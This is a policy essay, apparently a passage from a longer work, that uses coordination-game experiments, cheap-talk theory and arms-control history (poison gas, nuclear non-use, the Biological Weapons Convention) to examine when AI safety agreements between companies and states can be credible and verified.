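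Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested whether people coordinate better when more money is at stake. They gave each of 288 students at the University of East Anglia two slips of paper, marked A and B, and each student put one in an envelope. When both players earned the same, a random pair would have matched 75% of the time for £0.50 each, 72% for £5 and 96% for £15. When one player would earn a fifth more than the other, the rate was about 50% at all three stakes. However, the highest stakes also tripled the gap between the players' earnings, from £1 to £3, and they did not test high stakes with a small gap.

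Their students failed to coordinate about as often as the level-k model predicts, but their choices didn't follow the predicted pattern. In the game with payoffs of £5 and £6, the model with the same mix of players predicts that 30% of player 1s and 70% of player 2s will choose A. The actual figures were 50% and 42%, which chance could easily have produced. So the finding that unequal payoffs hurt coordination has held up better than the level-k explanation for it. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that players whose interests conflict may stop noticing the labels, or may stop trusting their partner to act on them.

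Rivals can find it harder to converge on an agreement that benefits them unequally. Suppose two AI companies are choosing between a long testing period before release and a cap on the computing power used in training, and both prefer either rule to none. The testing period is the better-known idea, but it benefits one company slightly more than the other. The experiments suggest that being better known may not be enough to make both companies choose it, and that reminding them how much is at stake may not help. Making the gains more equal might help, for example by compensating the company that gains less.

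*Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) provides some evidence that equalising gains helps people converge. It studied games with three equilibria, two of which are interchangeable. Suppose that two indistinguishable options would each pay both players $10, a third would pay both $9, and players get nothing if they choose differently. Players who go for $10 have an even chance of picking the same option, so they can expect $5. They would do better to choose the $9 option, because it is the only one of its kind. Faillo and colleagues found that people were less likely to reason their way to the distinctive option if it paid everyone less than the others did, and more likely to do so if it gave the players more equal payoffs. Developers choosing between several equally good safety standards could likewise be better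 off with a slightly worse one that is unlike the rest, but they may find that standard hard to accept.

But conflict does not always destroy a focal point. Most of the disadvantaged players in Schelling's game of heads and tails still chose heads, though they were answering a hypothetical question. In a later bargaining experiment by Isoni and colleagues (2014), described by the American Economic Association, two players divided up disks on a board and could communicate through a computer. If both claimed the same disk and neither withdrew, both got nothing. The position of the disks did not affect what either player was entitled to claim, but it still skewed the results, apparently because players expected each other to take the disks on their own side.

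### The least careful member

If one careless developer can cause a disaster for everyone, the care that the others take may be wasted. Economists study this situation with minimum-effort games, also called weak-link games. Each player chooses a level of effort and gives up more for a higher level, but the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Nobody gains by making more effort than that. If everyone is making the same effort, nobody gains by making less either, because that would lower the reward by more than it saved. Any level of effort is therefore an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all the players are best off at the highest.

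Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran seven sessions of such a game with 14 to 16 people each. By the tenth round, the minimum in every session was the lowest possible effort, and 72% of the players were choosing it. When people played in pairs, both almost always chose the highest effort after ten rounds.

The payoffs in a later experiment help to explain why size matters so much. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, a study that appeared in its final form in 2006, put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into imaginary firms of four employees. In each round, an employee chose an effort *E* of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

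200 − 5*E* + *B* × (the lowest effort in the firm)

in a currency worth a fifth of a cent per unit. *B* is a bonus rate that the experimenters set. When it was 6, four employees who all chose 40 earned 240 each, and four who all chose 0 earned 200 each. But an employee who chose 40 while a colleague chose 0 earned nothing.

Suppose all four employees are at 0 and one considers moving to 10. The extra effort costs 50 and brings in 60 if the other three do the same. The employee should move only if there is more than a 5/6 chance that all three will follow. If their decisions are independent, the employee must be 94% sure of each of them. The threshold would be 83% with a single partner and almost 99% with fourteen.

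Economists disagree about how far to generalise from these results. Colin Camerer concluded in 2003 that coordination failure is common, while others have since argued that it is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Van Huyck and colleagues' results with pairs show that coordination depends heavily on the design of the game, and a game in which one person can ruin everyone's efforts is close to the worst case for it. If each careful developer makes a disaster less likely, rather than the risk depending entirely on the least careful one, each has more reason to take care even if some do not.

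### Getting out of a bad equilibrium

Brandts and Cooper studied how a group can recover after failing. They kept the bonus rate at 6 for ten rounds, after which 45 of the 58 firms had a minimum effort of 0. They then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms. Of the 38 firms that were stuck at 0 when the rate rose, 27 had a higher minimum ten rounds later, including 15 in which all four employees chose an effort of 40. The other 11 were still at 0.

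Brandts and Cooper conclude that large increases in the bonus rate have no more impact than small ones. Among the firms that started at 0, all four employees reached 40 in 8 of the 14 firms whose rate rose to 8 or 10, but in only 7 of the 24 whose rate rose to 14. Payoffs alone don't easily explain this. At a rate of 8, an employee had to be about 85% sure that each colleague would move up from 0 before doing so too, compared with about 71% at a rate of 14. The increase seems to have worked mainly as a signal, because everyone saw it at the same moment and could expect the others to respond.

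A signal without a change in incentives had much less effect. In a control group, the experimenters stopped play after round ten and announced that the bonus rate would stay at 6. The employees' average effort rose from 9 to 16 in the next round, but the minimum did not change, and by round 15 average effort had fallen back to where it started. A public fresh start can prompt some people to try again without persuading enough of them. The announcement might have worked better if the employees had been able to talk to each other, or if someone had recommended a particular level of effort.

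Recovery also depended on people willing to lead. In all 38 firms, at least one employee raised their effort by two levels or more as soon as the bonus rate went up. Firms with more of these leaders tended to reach a higher minimum, although the relationship just missed statistical significance. More cautious colleagues often followed over the next few rounds, but they had to see what the leaders were doing. Brandts and Cooper showed every employee all four effort levels, without names. In related work, they found that firms recovered much less often when employees could see only the minimum. A monitoring body that reported only whether every developer had complied would hide the efforts of those that had taken the lead.

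Waiting to raise the rate made recovery harder. In the firms that spent twenty rounds at the low rate before it rose to 14, some employees still tried to lead, but they gave up sooner when the others did not quickly follow.

After twenty rounds, Brandts and Cooper lowered the bonus rate in some of the firms that had been at 14. Cutting it to 10 did no harm, but cutting it back to 6 sharply reduced the minimum, though not to its original level. Eight of the ten firms cut to 6 had a minimum above 0 at the time. In two of them, all four employees stayed at 40 to the end. In the other six, at least one employee dropped below the old minimum. Two of these firms recovered because the remaining employees held steady, while in the other four somebody retaliated or became discouraged, and the minimum fell for good. So a temporary incentive can have a lasting effect, but a group may lose the gain if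 its members respond to one person's lapse by lapsing themselves.

### From students to companies and states

The findings on group size are encouraging for AI because only a handful of companies and two or three states are near the frontier. They also deal with one another repeatedly. In the 1990 experiments, pairs who stayed together made more effort in the final round than players who got a new partner each time. But the relevant group includes everyone who could cause the harm. If a dozen more developers catch up with today's leaders, the group will be more like the large ones that collapsed.

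The review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* points out that most experimenters have used one-shot games with limited communication. Companies and states can talk to each other, which should help, but the kind of talk matters. According to Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, two-way communication works better when players need reassurance, and one-way communication works better when they have to settle on one of several outcomes. If two players speak at once, each may propose their own favourite, although further rounds of talk reduce this problem. Rivals who need both reassurance and a choice between rules may therefore do best if one side proposes a rule and all sides then commit to it.

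Promises may also help more than theory suggests. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate in a stag hunt is not credible, for the same reason that promises meant little in the earlier example of two AI companies. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri cite experiments by Gary Charness and others in which such promises did help. Kenneth Clark and colleagues reported less encouraging results in 2001, and a company with billions of dollars at stake may be more willing to break its word than a student in an experiment.

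Companies and states are organisations, so experiments on group decisions also matter. Small groups that decide together match each other's choices more often than individuals do when their interests coincide, but they do not always do better when interests conflict, especially if the conflict is substantial. Conflicting interests are the more relevant case for AI, because rivals rarely gain equally from any rule.

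The largest difference between these experiments and AI development is the reward for defecting. In a minimum-effort game, a player who makes no effort saves its cost but gains nothing from the others' efforts, whereas a developer that skips precautions might win the market. Competition can help if it rewards the right thing, since experimental groups raised their minimum effort when only the group with the higher minimum got paid. But AI developers compete mostly on capability, which pushes them towards speed. The experiments therefore apply to AI only where joint restraint is an equilibrium.

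The students also knew their payoffs exactly, while AI developers disagree about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Most of Brandts and Cooper's firms fell into the bad equilibrium before getting out of it, which cost each employee well under a dollar a round, but AI developers who fail to coordinate might not get another chance.

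## What makes a focal point credible

Developers who want to escape a bad equilibrium need a proposal that is both well known and credible, meaning that each developer has reason to expect the others to follow it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. The proposal was well known but not credible, because no developer had much reason to think that the others would pause.

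A focal point is credible when each actor has good grounds to expect the others to follow it, and expects this strongly enough that following it is also the actor's own best choice. In the earlier example of two companies, "strongly enough" meant a probability above two-thirds. Actors have such grounds when four conditions hold:

1. Each actor does better by following the focal point than by departing from it, provided that the others follow it.
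2. Everyone can tell what counts as following it.
3. The others notice a breach in time to respond before it has paid off.
4. Actors keep following it even though they suspect that one of them may only be pretending.

Experimenters sometimes use a simpler definition. *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005) defines a credible assignment as one that participants follow. This definition works in a laboratory, where the results arrive within the hour, but governments and companies have to judge a proposal before they know whether anyone will follow it.

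Three of the conditions resemble items on Dafoe's list of what makes cooperation on AI more likely. He also listed trust between the parties. The condition about pretence is weaker than a requirement of trust, because rivals who distrust each other can still keep an agreement if they would gain little by pretending.

### When talk is enough

The easiest way to create an expectation is to announce what you will do. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) examines messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. It applies two tests to messages about the speaker's plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who meant it would want the listener to believe it.

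Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and Susan tells him which restaurant she is going to. Her message passes both tests, so he can believe her. Farrell and Rabin use this example to criticise the emphasis on focal points. The obvious meeting place in their imaginary town is a poor diner at the railway station, where a shared meal is worth 1 to each person. A shared meal at any of three better restaurants is worth 3, and Susan can get them to one of these by naming it. Existing focal points seldom suit the problem at hand, and small groups can usually talk. AI developers are also a small group, so they don't have to settle for an existing focal point.

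In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. The speaker would rather defect even if the listener believed the promise, and wants the listener to cooperate whether or not the speaker plans to.

The stag hunt is harder to judge. In the version that Farrell and Rabin take from Robert Aumann, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because if the partner believes it, the hunter who made it does best by keeping it. But it is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits, like the racing company in the earlier example, also gains if the partner believes the promise, getting 8 instead of 7. This is why Aumann argued, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information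 about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested the argument on students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds of a stag hunt with anonymous, changing partners. In sessions without messages, they chose the cooperative option 35% of the time. In other sessions, one member of each pair first sent the other a slip of paper marked with their intended choice. Of 330 such messages, 315 promised cooperation, and both players cooperated after 282 of those promises, or 90%. Charness used three sets of payoffs, and how sure a player had to be of the partner's cooperation for cooperating to be worthwhile ranged from 67% to 88%, but the results barely differed.

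The promises worked much less well in a further set of sessions, where everyone knew that senders had fixed their own choice before they ticked the slip. Both players cooperated after only 46% of the promises. Two of the six groups cooperated nearly all the time, two soon almost stopped, and two were still mixed at the end. A sender who has yet to choose has a reason to keep a promise that the partner believes, whereas one who has already chosen can only try to profit from that choice. If companies judge one another in the same way, a company's pledge to test models for longer will be more credible if it comes before the company sets a release date.

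Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check that the students were not simply keeping their word. Senders promised to cooperate 71 times out of 90, but both players cooperated after only one of those promises.

Other evidence gives Aumann more support. Charness reports an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players announced their plans at the same time. In a stag hunt like Aumann's, players who had both promised to cooperate kept only 50% of their promises. They kept 96% in a similar game where someone planning not to cooperate gained nothing by misleading the partner. The second game also required slightly less confidence in the partner, 80% instead of 88%, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. Suspicion that a partner may be pretending can evidently make cooperation much less likely, even when it is in everyone's interest.

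Talk can also convey facts, such as how safe a developer's AI model is. Farrell and Rabin describe a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which vague claims can be believable when precise ones are not. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and a developer always wants a regulator to think its AI model is 10 points safer than it is. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would add 10, and if the regulator subtracted 10 to correct for this, the developer would add 20. Now suppose the developer can report only "low" or "high", and the regulator takes "low" to mean a score below 30. The regulator will then assume the average score in each range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A developer with a score of 20 would like the regulator to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly reports "low". A few broad safety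 levels may therefore be more credible than an exact score, as long as the incentive to exaggerate is small. If the developer wanted to seem 25 points safer or more, even a report of "low" or "high" would carry no information.

### Recommendations from outsiders

Rivals who doubt one another's promises may still follow a recommendation from a third party. In *Credible assignments in coordination games*, Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) had an arbiter publicly recommend one equilibrium to pairs of players. Each player did best by following the recommendation if the other followed it. But players did not find this reason enough to comply when another equilibrium would have paid both of them more, or when the arbiter treated identical players unequally.

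A proposal can therefore fail even if everyone has a reason to follow it when others do, because each actor suspects that the others are considering a better or fairer option. Credibility depends partly on the alternatives. A weak safety standard might satisfy all four conditions in theory but lose credibility once somebody suggests a stronger one that would leave every company better off.

Recommendations work better when they point to the outcome that is best for everyone. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* reports a later stag hunt experiment in which most participants failed to reach the better outcome without a recommendation and most reached it with one, even when they had something slightly weaker than common knowledge of the recommendation. Larger groups with a reason to free-ride are harder to guide. In the 2005 public goods experiment,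 groups of four repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a common fund, and they had trouble reaching the outcome that was best for the group even with a non-binding message.

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, studied a game with more conflict, known as Hawk/Dove or Chicken. Two people dispute something valuable, and each can insist or defer. In their illustration, if only one player insists, that player gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both defer, each gets 1, and if both insist, each loses 1. A player should defer if the other is more than 50% likely to insist. In the two stable outcomes where the players make definite choices, one insists and the other defers, so each player prefers a different outcome.

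Messages that highlighted one of these outcomes tended to produce it, even when the players could see that a mechanical device had picked the message at random. A message from another participant had a stronger effect than the device only if the experimenters had chosen that participant on merit. McAdams and Nadler take these results as evidence that a law can change behaviour by drawing attention to an outcome, independently of any penalty or respect for the lawmaker. The results also suggest that an international AI body could influence states without having any power over them, and that it would have more influence if states thought it competent.

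These players accepted an unequal outcome, unlike those who ignored the arbiter. This may be because Hawk/Dove had no fairer equilibrium than the one in the message. An equal split was not stable, since a player who expected the other to defer would insist. McAdams and Nadler also note that their theory applies only if both sides see open conflict as the worst outcome. If one side values the prize enough to fight for it, the players no longer have a coordination problem for a message to solve.

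### How likely detection must be

Promises and recommendations are not enough if an actor can gain by breaking an agreement that the others keep. Suppose that a company earns 4 by complying along with its rivals, and 5 by cheating if nobody detects it. If its rivals do detect it, they go back to racing and the company earns 2. When the probability of detection is *d*, cheating is worth on average

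5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*.

Compliance is better when 4 > 5 − 3*d*, or *d* > 1/3. Cheating is worth 4.4 at a 20% chance of detection, so the company cheats, but only 3.5 at 50%, so it complies. With no chance of detection, this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the company cheats whatever it expects its rival to do. Monitoring can turn it into an assurance game, where a focal point can help by giving each company reason to expect the other to comply.

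The necessary probability rises with the value of getting away with it:

| Value of undetected cheating | Compliance is best if detection is likelier than |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 67% |
| 12 | 80% |
| 20 | 89% |

A company that hopes to release a slightly better product might be near the top of this table, while a government that expects a secret lead in AI to bring lasting military dominance would be near the bottom or past the last row.

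A vague rule makes matters worse because it leads to false accusations. Suppose there is a 20% chance that rivals will mistake an honest company's behaviour for a breach and go back to racing. Compliance is then worth only 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, and the probability of detecting real cheating has to exceed 47% instead of 33%. A clearer rule can therefore partly substitute for better inspections.

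Detection must also come soon enough to deter cheating, and how soon depends on how long the actors expect to keep dealing with each other. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann said that the theory of repeated games can account for cooperation, trust and even revenge among purely self-interested people. Actors who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to guard their reputations. Suppose that the payoffs above recur every quarter, and that rivals always discover cheating eventually and then race permanently. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that the contest will end for some outside reason, cheating is not worthwhile if it is discovered within ten quarters. If the chance is 30%, discovery must come within three quarters, and if it is 50%, within one. These figures leave out any benefit from being ahead when the contest ends, which would shorten the deadlines. Concern for reputation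 therefore deters cheating least when developers think a decisive breakthrough is near.

### Making pretence expensive

Under these payoffs, a company that intends to cheat has an incentive to sign the agreement, because it never does worse than if it refused. It earns 5 if it escapes detection and 2 if it is caught, and it would have earned 2 without an agreement.

A costly signal can separate sincere companies from insincere ones. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who wants the more demanding post whether or not she has the ability for it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim to have it. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, she can prove her ability with a qualification that a less able person would find too hard to be worth getting. Suppose, similarly, that letting inspectors monitor its chips lowers a company's payoff by 1 if it intends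 to comply, and by 4 if it intends to cheat, because it must then hide what it is doing. A sincere company earns 4 − 1 = 3 by accepting the inspectors, which is more than the 2 it gets from a general race. A pretender would earn at most 5 − 4 = 1, so it refuses them.

The signal works because sending it reduces a pretender's payoff more than a sincere company's. A donation of 1.5 to safety research would cost both companies the same, and both would make it, because the sincere company would still have 2.5 and an undetected pretender would still have 3.5.

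Penalties can also discourage parties from pretending to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin note that a proposal to cooperate becomes self-signalling if the punishment leaves a cheater sufficiently worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Suppose each company deposits a bond of 3 and loses it if its rivals catch it cheating. Detected cheating then has a payoff of −1. Complying is the best choice when the chance of detection is above 17%. Above 50%, a company does better to stay out than to sign and cheat.

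*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes bonds of this kind as part of a public register. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Each plan would have a date and follow a standard format, so that others could compare it with what happened. An organisation that failed to act when its trigger occurred would lose its bond. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because they value the freedom that a precise trigger takes away. Somebody would also have to rule on whether a trigger had occurred, and a company with a large bond at stake would have good reason to dispute that it had.

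Schelling's work offers a simpler way to judge a commitment. As the Nobel Prize committee explains, a commitment works if it would be hard to undo. A company can rewrite a policy on its website in an afternoon, but it would have more trouble escaping a contract that lets its customers leave if the company drops a safety test.

### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional commitment is a pledge to act that takes effect only if specified others act too. Suppose six companies draft a pledge that binds nobody until five have signed. A company that signs early can keep racing while it waits. If too few sign, all six race and each earns 2, as they would have without the pledge. In the earlier six-company example, each company had to be about 92% sure of every rival before restraining itself. Here a company can sign without being sure of anyone, because the pledge removes the danger of restraining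 alone.

The pledge does not remove the temptation to cheat in secret. Once it takes effect, undetected cheating still yields 5 and compliance yields 4, so each company complies only if the chance of detection is above one-third. A company that plans to cheat may even be eager to sign, because its signature helps bind the rivals it hopes to overtake. Five signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many companies intend to comply.

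The threshold of five signatures out of six also matters. If five companies have signed and the sixth can earn 5 by openly racing against them, it will stay out, and each company may hold back hoping to be that sixth. Requiring all six signatures solves this problem, because every company then knows that its refusal would leave everyone with 2, but it also lets a single stubborn company block the pledge. A lower threshold makes sense if one outsider cannot do much harm, or if the signatories can make staying out unprofitable, such as by refusing to sell chips to the outsider.

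Conditions can also loosen a commitment. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, a frontier AI company, has proposed letting a developer lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha considers this the right kind of mechanism because it is transparent and responds to what others do, but objects that it relaxes commitments when it could strengthen them. Such a clause protects a careful company from falling behind a careless one. But if every company adopted it, one careless developer could allow all the others to lower their safeguards, much as one person's low effort reduced the effort of whole groups in the minimum-effort experiments. A company might also invoke the clause because it wrongly believes a rival lacks the safeguards, unless somebody checks.

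### What outsiders can verify in AI development

As of 2026, the chance of detecting a breach depends heavily on what an agreement limits. Large data centres are the easiest to monitor. The biggest ones built for AI draw about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and outsiders can estimate their capacity from satellite pictures, building permits and grid connections. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors with access to sales records could trace many of the chips. But smugglers have already moved restricted chips across borders, and a state could spread its chips over many small sites.

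*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors under the first START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union kept a permanent presence at certain facilities. They could examine every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. Inspectors could watch the gates of a data centre for chips in much the same way, but they could not stop the owner of a trained model from copying it out over a network.

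Training runs are harder to check than buildings. Electricity use can show that chips are busy, but it doesn't reliably show whether they are training a new model or serving customers. An inspector could instead require a developer to keep records of the training, then rerun a random sample of short segments and check that the results match. If the developer has falsified 5% of the segments, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one. If it has falsified 1%, the chance is 26%, which is too low to deter cheating in the example above, though a sample of 41 would be enough. It is harder to show that the developer has declared all its chips, since checking the records from one data centre won't uncover another that the inspector doesn't know exists. The inspector would also need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

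Company processes leave behind documents and witnesses. According to Mengesha, the safety policies of leading developers name the bodies that make decisions and require documents such as capability reports. An auditor, or an evaluator embedded in the company, can check whether a required test took place and whether managers acted on the result. Judging whether the test was good is much harder, because a model that shows no dangerous ability in a test may show it when prompted differently.

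New algorithms and secret state projects are the hardest things to verify. A better training method can make the same chips far more productive, and it may exist only in a few people's heads and some computer files. In such cases the best source is often someone who knows about the work. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, before international inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Protecting AI workers who report a breach may therefore be as useful as adding satellite monitoring.

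Combining several weak methods makes detection more likely. If satellites, chip records and informants each have an independent 15% chance of revealing a breach, the chance that at least one reveals it is 39%, which is just enough when undetected cheating has a payoff of 5. But a careful cheat will try to evade all three at once, so the true figure is probably lower.

Governments and companies limit verification to protect their secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of checking the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing proprietary information. AI companies have similar fears. Verification could also show a leader how close its rivals are, which is a danger in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Inspectors can reduce both problems by reporting only whether a company has complied, but this sacrifices the openness that helped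 groups recover in the experiments.

### Four questions to ask of a proposal

Anyone can assess a treaty, standard, limit or pledge by asking whether it meets the four conditions. The 2023 letter does badly on all four.

| Question | The six-month pause |
|---|---|
| If the others follow it, does each actor do best by following it too? | Doubtful. Developers disagreed about the danger, and each could gain by training while its rivals waited |
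| Can everyone tell what counts as following it? | Partly. Six months is clear, but there was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" |
| Would the others notice a breach in time? | Unlikely. The letter called for a verifiable pause, but nobody had the job of checking |
| Would it survive the suspicion that someone is pretending? | No. A developer could have announced a pause and prepared its next training run at no cost |

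An agreement's credibility can change even if its text stays the same. If better methods let a developer use a warehouse to train a model that once needed a gigawatt of power, a limit verified by satellite pictures will lose its credibility, no matter how many governments have signed it.

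## Absolute prohibitions: poison gas, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI red lines

It is usually easier to tell whether someone has broken a complete ban than whether they have exceeded a limit. Schelling applied this idea to war, where enemies who would both like to limit the fighting often can't negotiate, so each has to guess which limits the other will observe. He concluded that their tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, not only in degree.

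One of his examples was poison gas. *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, which quotes him, lists some rules that the two sides in the Second World War might have followed: using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, but neither side could know which one the other had in mind, and "no gas" was the obvious guess.

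Schelling also imagined a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. They can restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, who may use them or how often. He predicted that people who chose a simple limit, such as no nuclear weapons at all, would match others, while people who chose anything more elaborate would match few or none. But "no limits at all" is just as simple, so people looking for a simple answer might not choose restraint.

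Partial limits also tend to break down over time. Suppose two armies agree to use gas only against soldiers. Gas drifts and soldiers fight near towns, so an incident that might be a breach happens every month. If each incident has a 5% chance of ending the agreement, the agreement has only about a 5% chance of lasting five years. If a complete ban led to one such incident a year, its chance of lasting five years would be 77%.

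Enemies will go to some trouble to respect a clear limit. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that American planes did not bomb air bases in China during the Korean War. The unspoken rule was that Chinese attacks had to come from North Korea, so Chinese planes based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

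### Poison gas in the Second World War

The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of gas but almost never used it in battle. Moral revulsion can't explain Germany's restraint, since the Nazi government murdered well over a million people with gas in its death camps. Schelling did not think the restraint was explained by the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had outlawed chemical weapons in war. He thought the treaty gave both sides a rule they could keep if they chose to, and each had to worry that the other would retaliate if it broke the rule.

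The main rival to the focal-point explanation is deterrence. Britain warned in 1942 that it would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union, and President Roosevelt made a similar threat in 1943. The best evidence for deterrence comes from wars in which the victims could not retaliate with gas. "No gas" was just as simple a rule in those wars, but it did not prevent gas attacks. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China.

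Gas was also awkward to use because its effect depended on the weather, most soldiers had masks, and an attacking army had to cross ground it had contaminated with gas. This helps explain why generals seldom asked for it, but gas would have been useful in some situations, such as against troops landing on a crowded beach. Britain planned to use it that way if Germany invaded in 1940. In 1944, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany, and they advised against it.

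Deterrence and impracticality can explain why both sides preferred a war without gas to one in which both used it, but they explain less well why neither side used small amounts of gas where it would have helped most. A threat to retaliate works best if both sides know what will trigger it, and "any gas at all" was the clearest trigger available. The focal point therefore probably helped set the limit at zero, but the threat of retaliation did more to keep it there.

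### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Schelling gave much of the credit to a convention that nuclear weapons are different from all others. By about 1960, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. The convention covered those weapons too, so it didn't depend only on destructive power.

The American government at first tried to end the convention against using nuclear weapons. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Two years later, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". By 1964, President Johnson was saying that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that no nation had used a nuclear weapon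 for 19 dangerous years. Schelling took this to mean that non-use had become an investment that grew more valuable every year.

Protecting the convention meant giving up some things that might have been useful. Opponents of the neutron bomb, which kills people with relatively little damage to buildings, argued that its limited effects would tempt armies to use it and so blur the line. Others opposed digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, because the world might get used to them. A proposal in the 1970s was to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss it unanimously, without argument.

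Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. It explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, since neither opponent had any. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders held back in such wars because they came to see using these weapons as wrong, not merely unwise. There are other possible reasons. In Korea and Vietnam, American leaders had to consider how the Soviet Union would respond, and their military planners often doubted that there were suitable targets.

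Survey experiments suggest that the American public doesn't feel much of a taboo against using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. Some read that nuclear and conventional attacks were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and others that a nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed. In Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), respondents chose between a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city.

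| Scenario | Share who preferred the nuclear attack |
|---|---|
| Laboratory: both attacks 90% likely to succeed | 19% |
| Laboratory: nuclear attack 90% likely to succeed, conventional attack 45% | 51% |
| Iran: nuclear attack would kill 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Iran: nuclear attack would kill 2 million civilians | 48% |

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong public taboo, but they weaken Schelling's account less. In the 2013 study, people who opposed the nuclear attack did so mainly because they feared a precedent that could lead others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That fear can sustain a convention even if nobody feels revulsion. The respondents were also members of the public reacting to a story, while presidents and generals decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Still, a president who broke the convention might face less anger at home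 than Tannenwald's argument implies.

An absolute rule also has no obvious fallback. Schelling wrote that nobody knows whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea. The horror of Hiroshima might have returned more strongly, or governments might have concluded that the weapons were useful after all. If they had then tried to agree on a partial limit, they would have had to decide which weapon sizes, targets and occasions to allow, questions they could ignore while the rule was no use at all.

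### The Biological Weapons Convention

If one army uses gas or a nuclear weapon on another, the victim finds out almost at once. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, all of which a state can do in secret. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the treaty has no formal inspection process. Its members share information voluntarily and are supposed to settle suspicions by consulting one another. They can also complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

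The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments could not disprove this, and they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

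The Soviet government had therefore been cheating for about fourteen years. Even in the earlier example where the contest was likely to last longest, discovery would deter cheating only if it came within ten quarters, or two and a half years. No one could have expected the convention to expose a secret programme that quickly.

The ban on biological weapons was simple to state, but it did not make the parties believe one another. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it. The ban was also less clear than it looked. Members may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, so the same flask of anthrax can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent.

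The convention may still have done some good, since the Soviet Union hid its programme and no government today openly defends having biological weapons. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a large arsenal.

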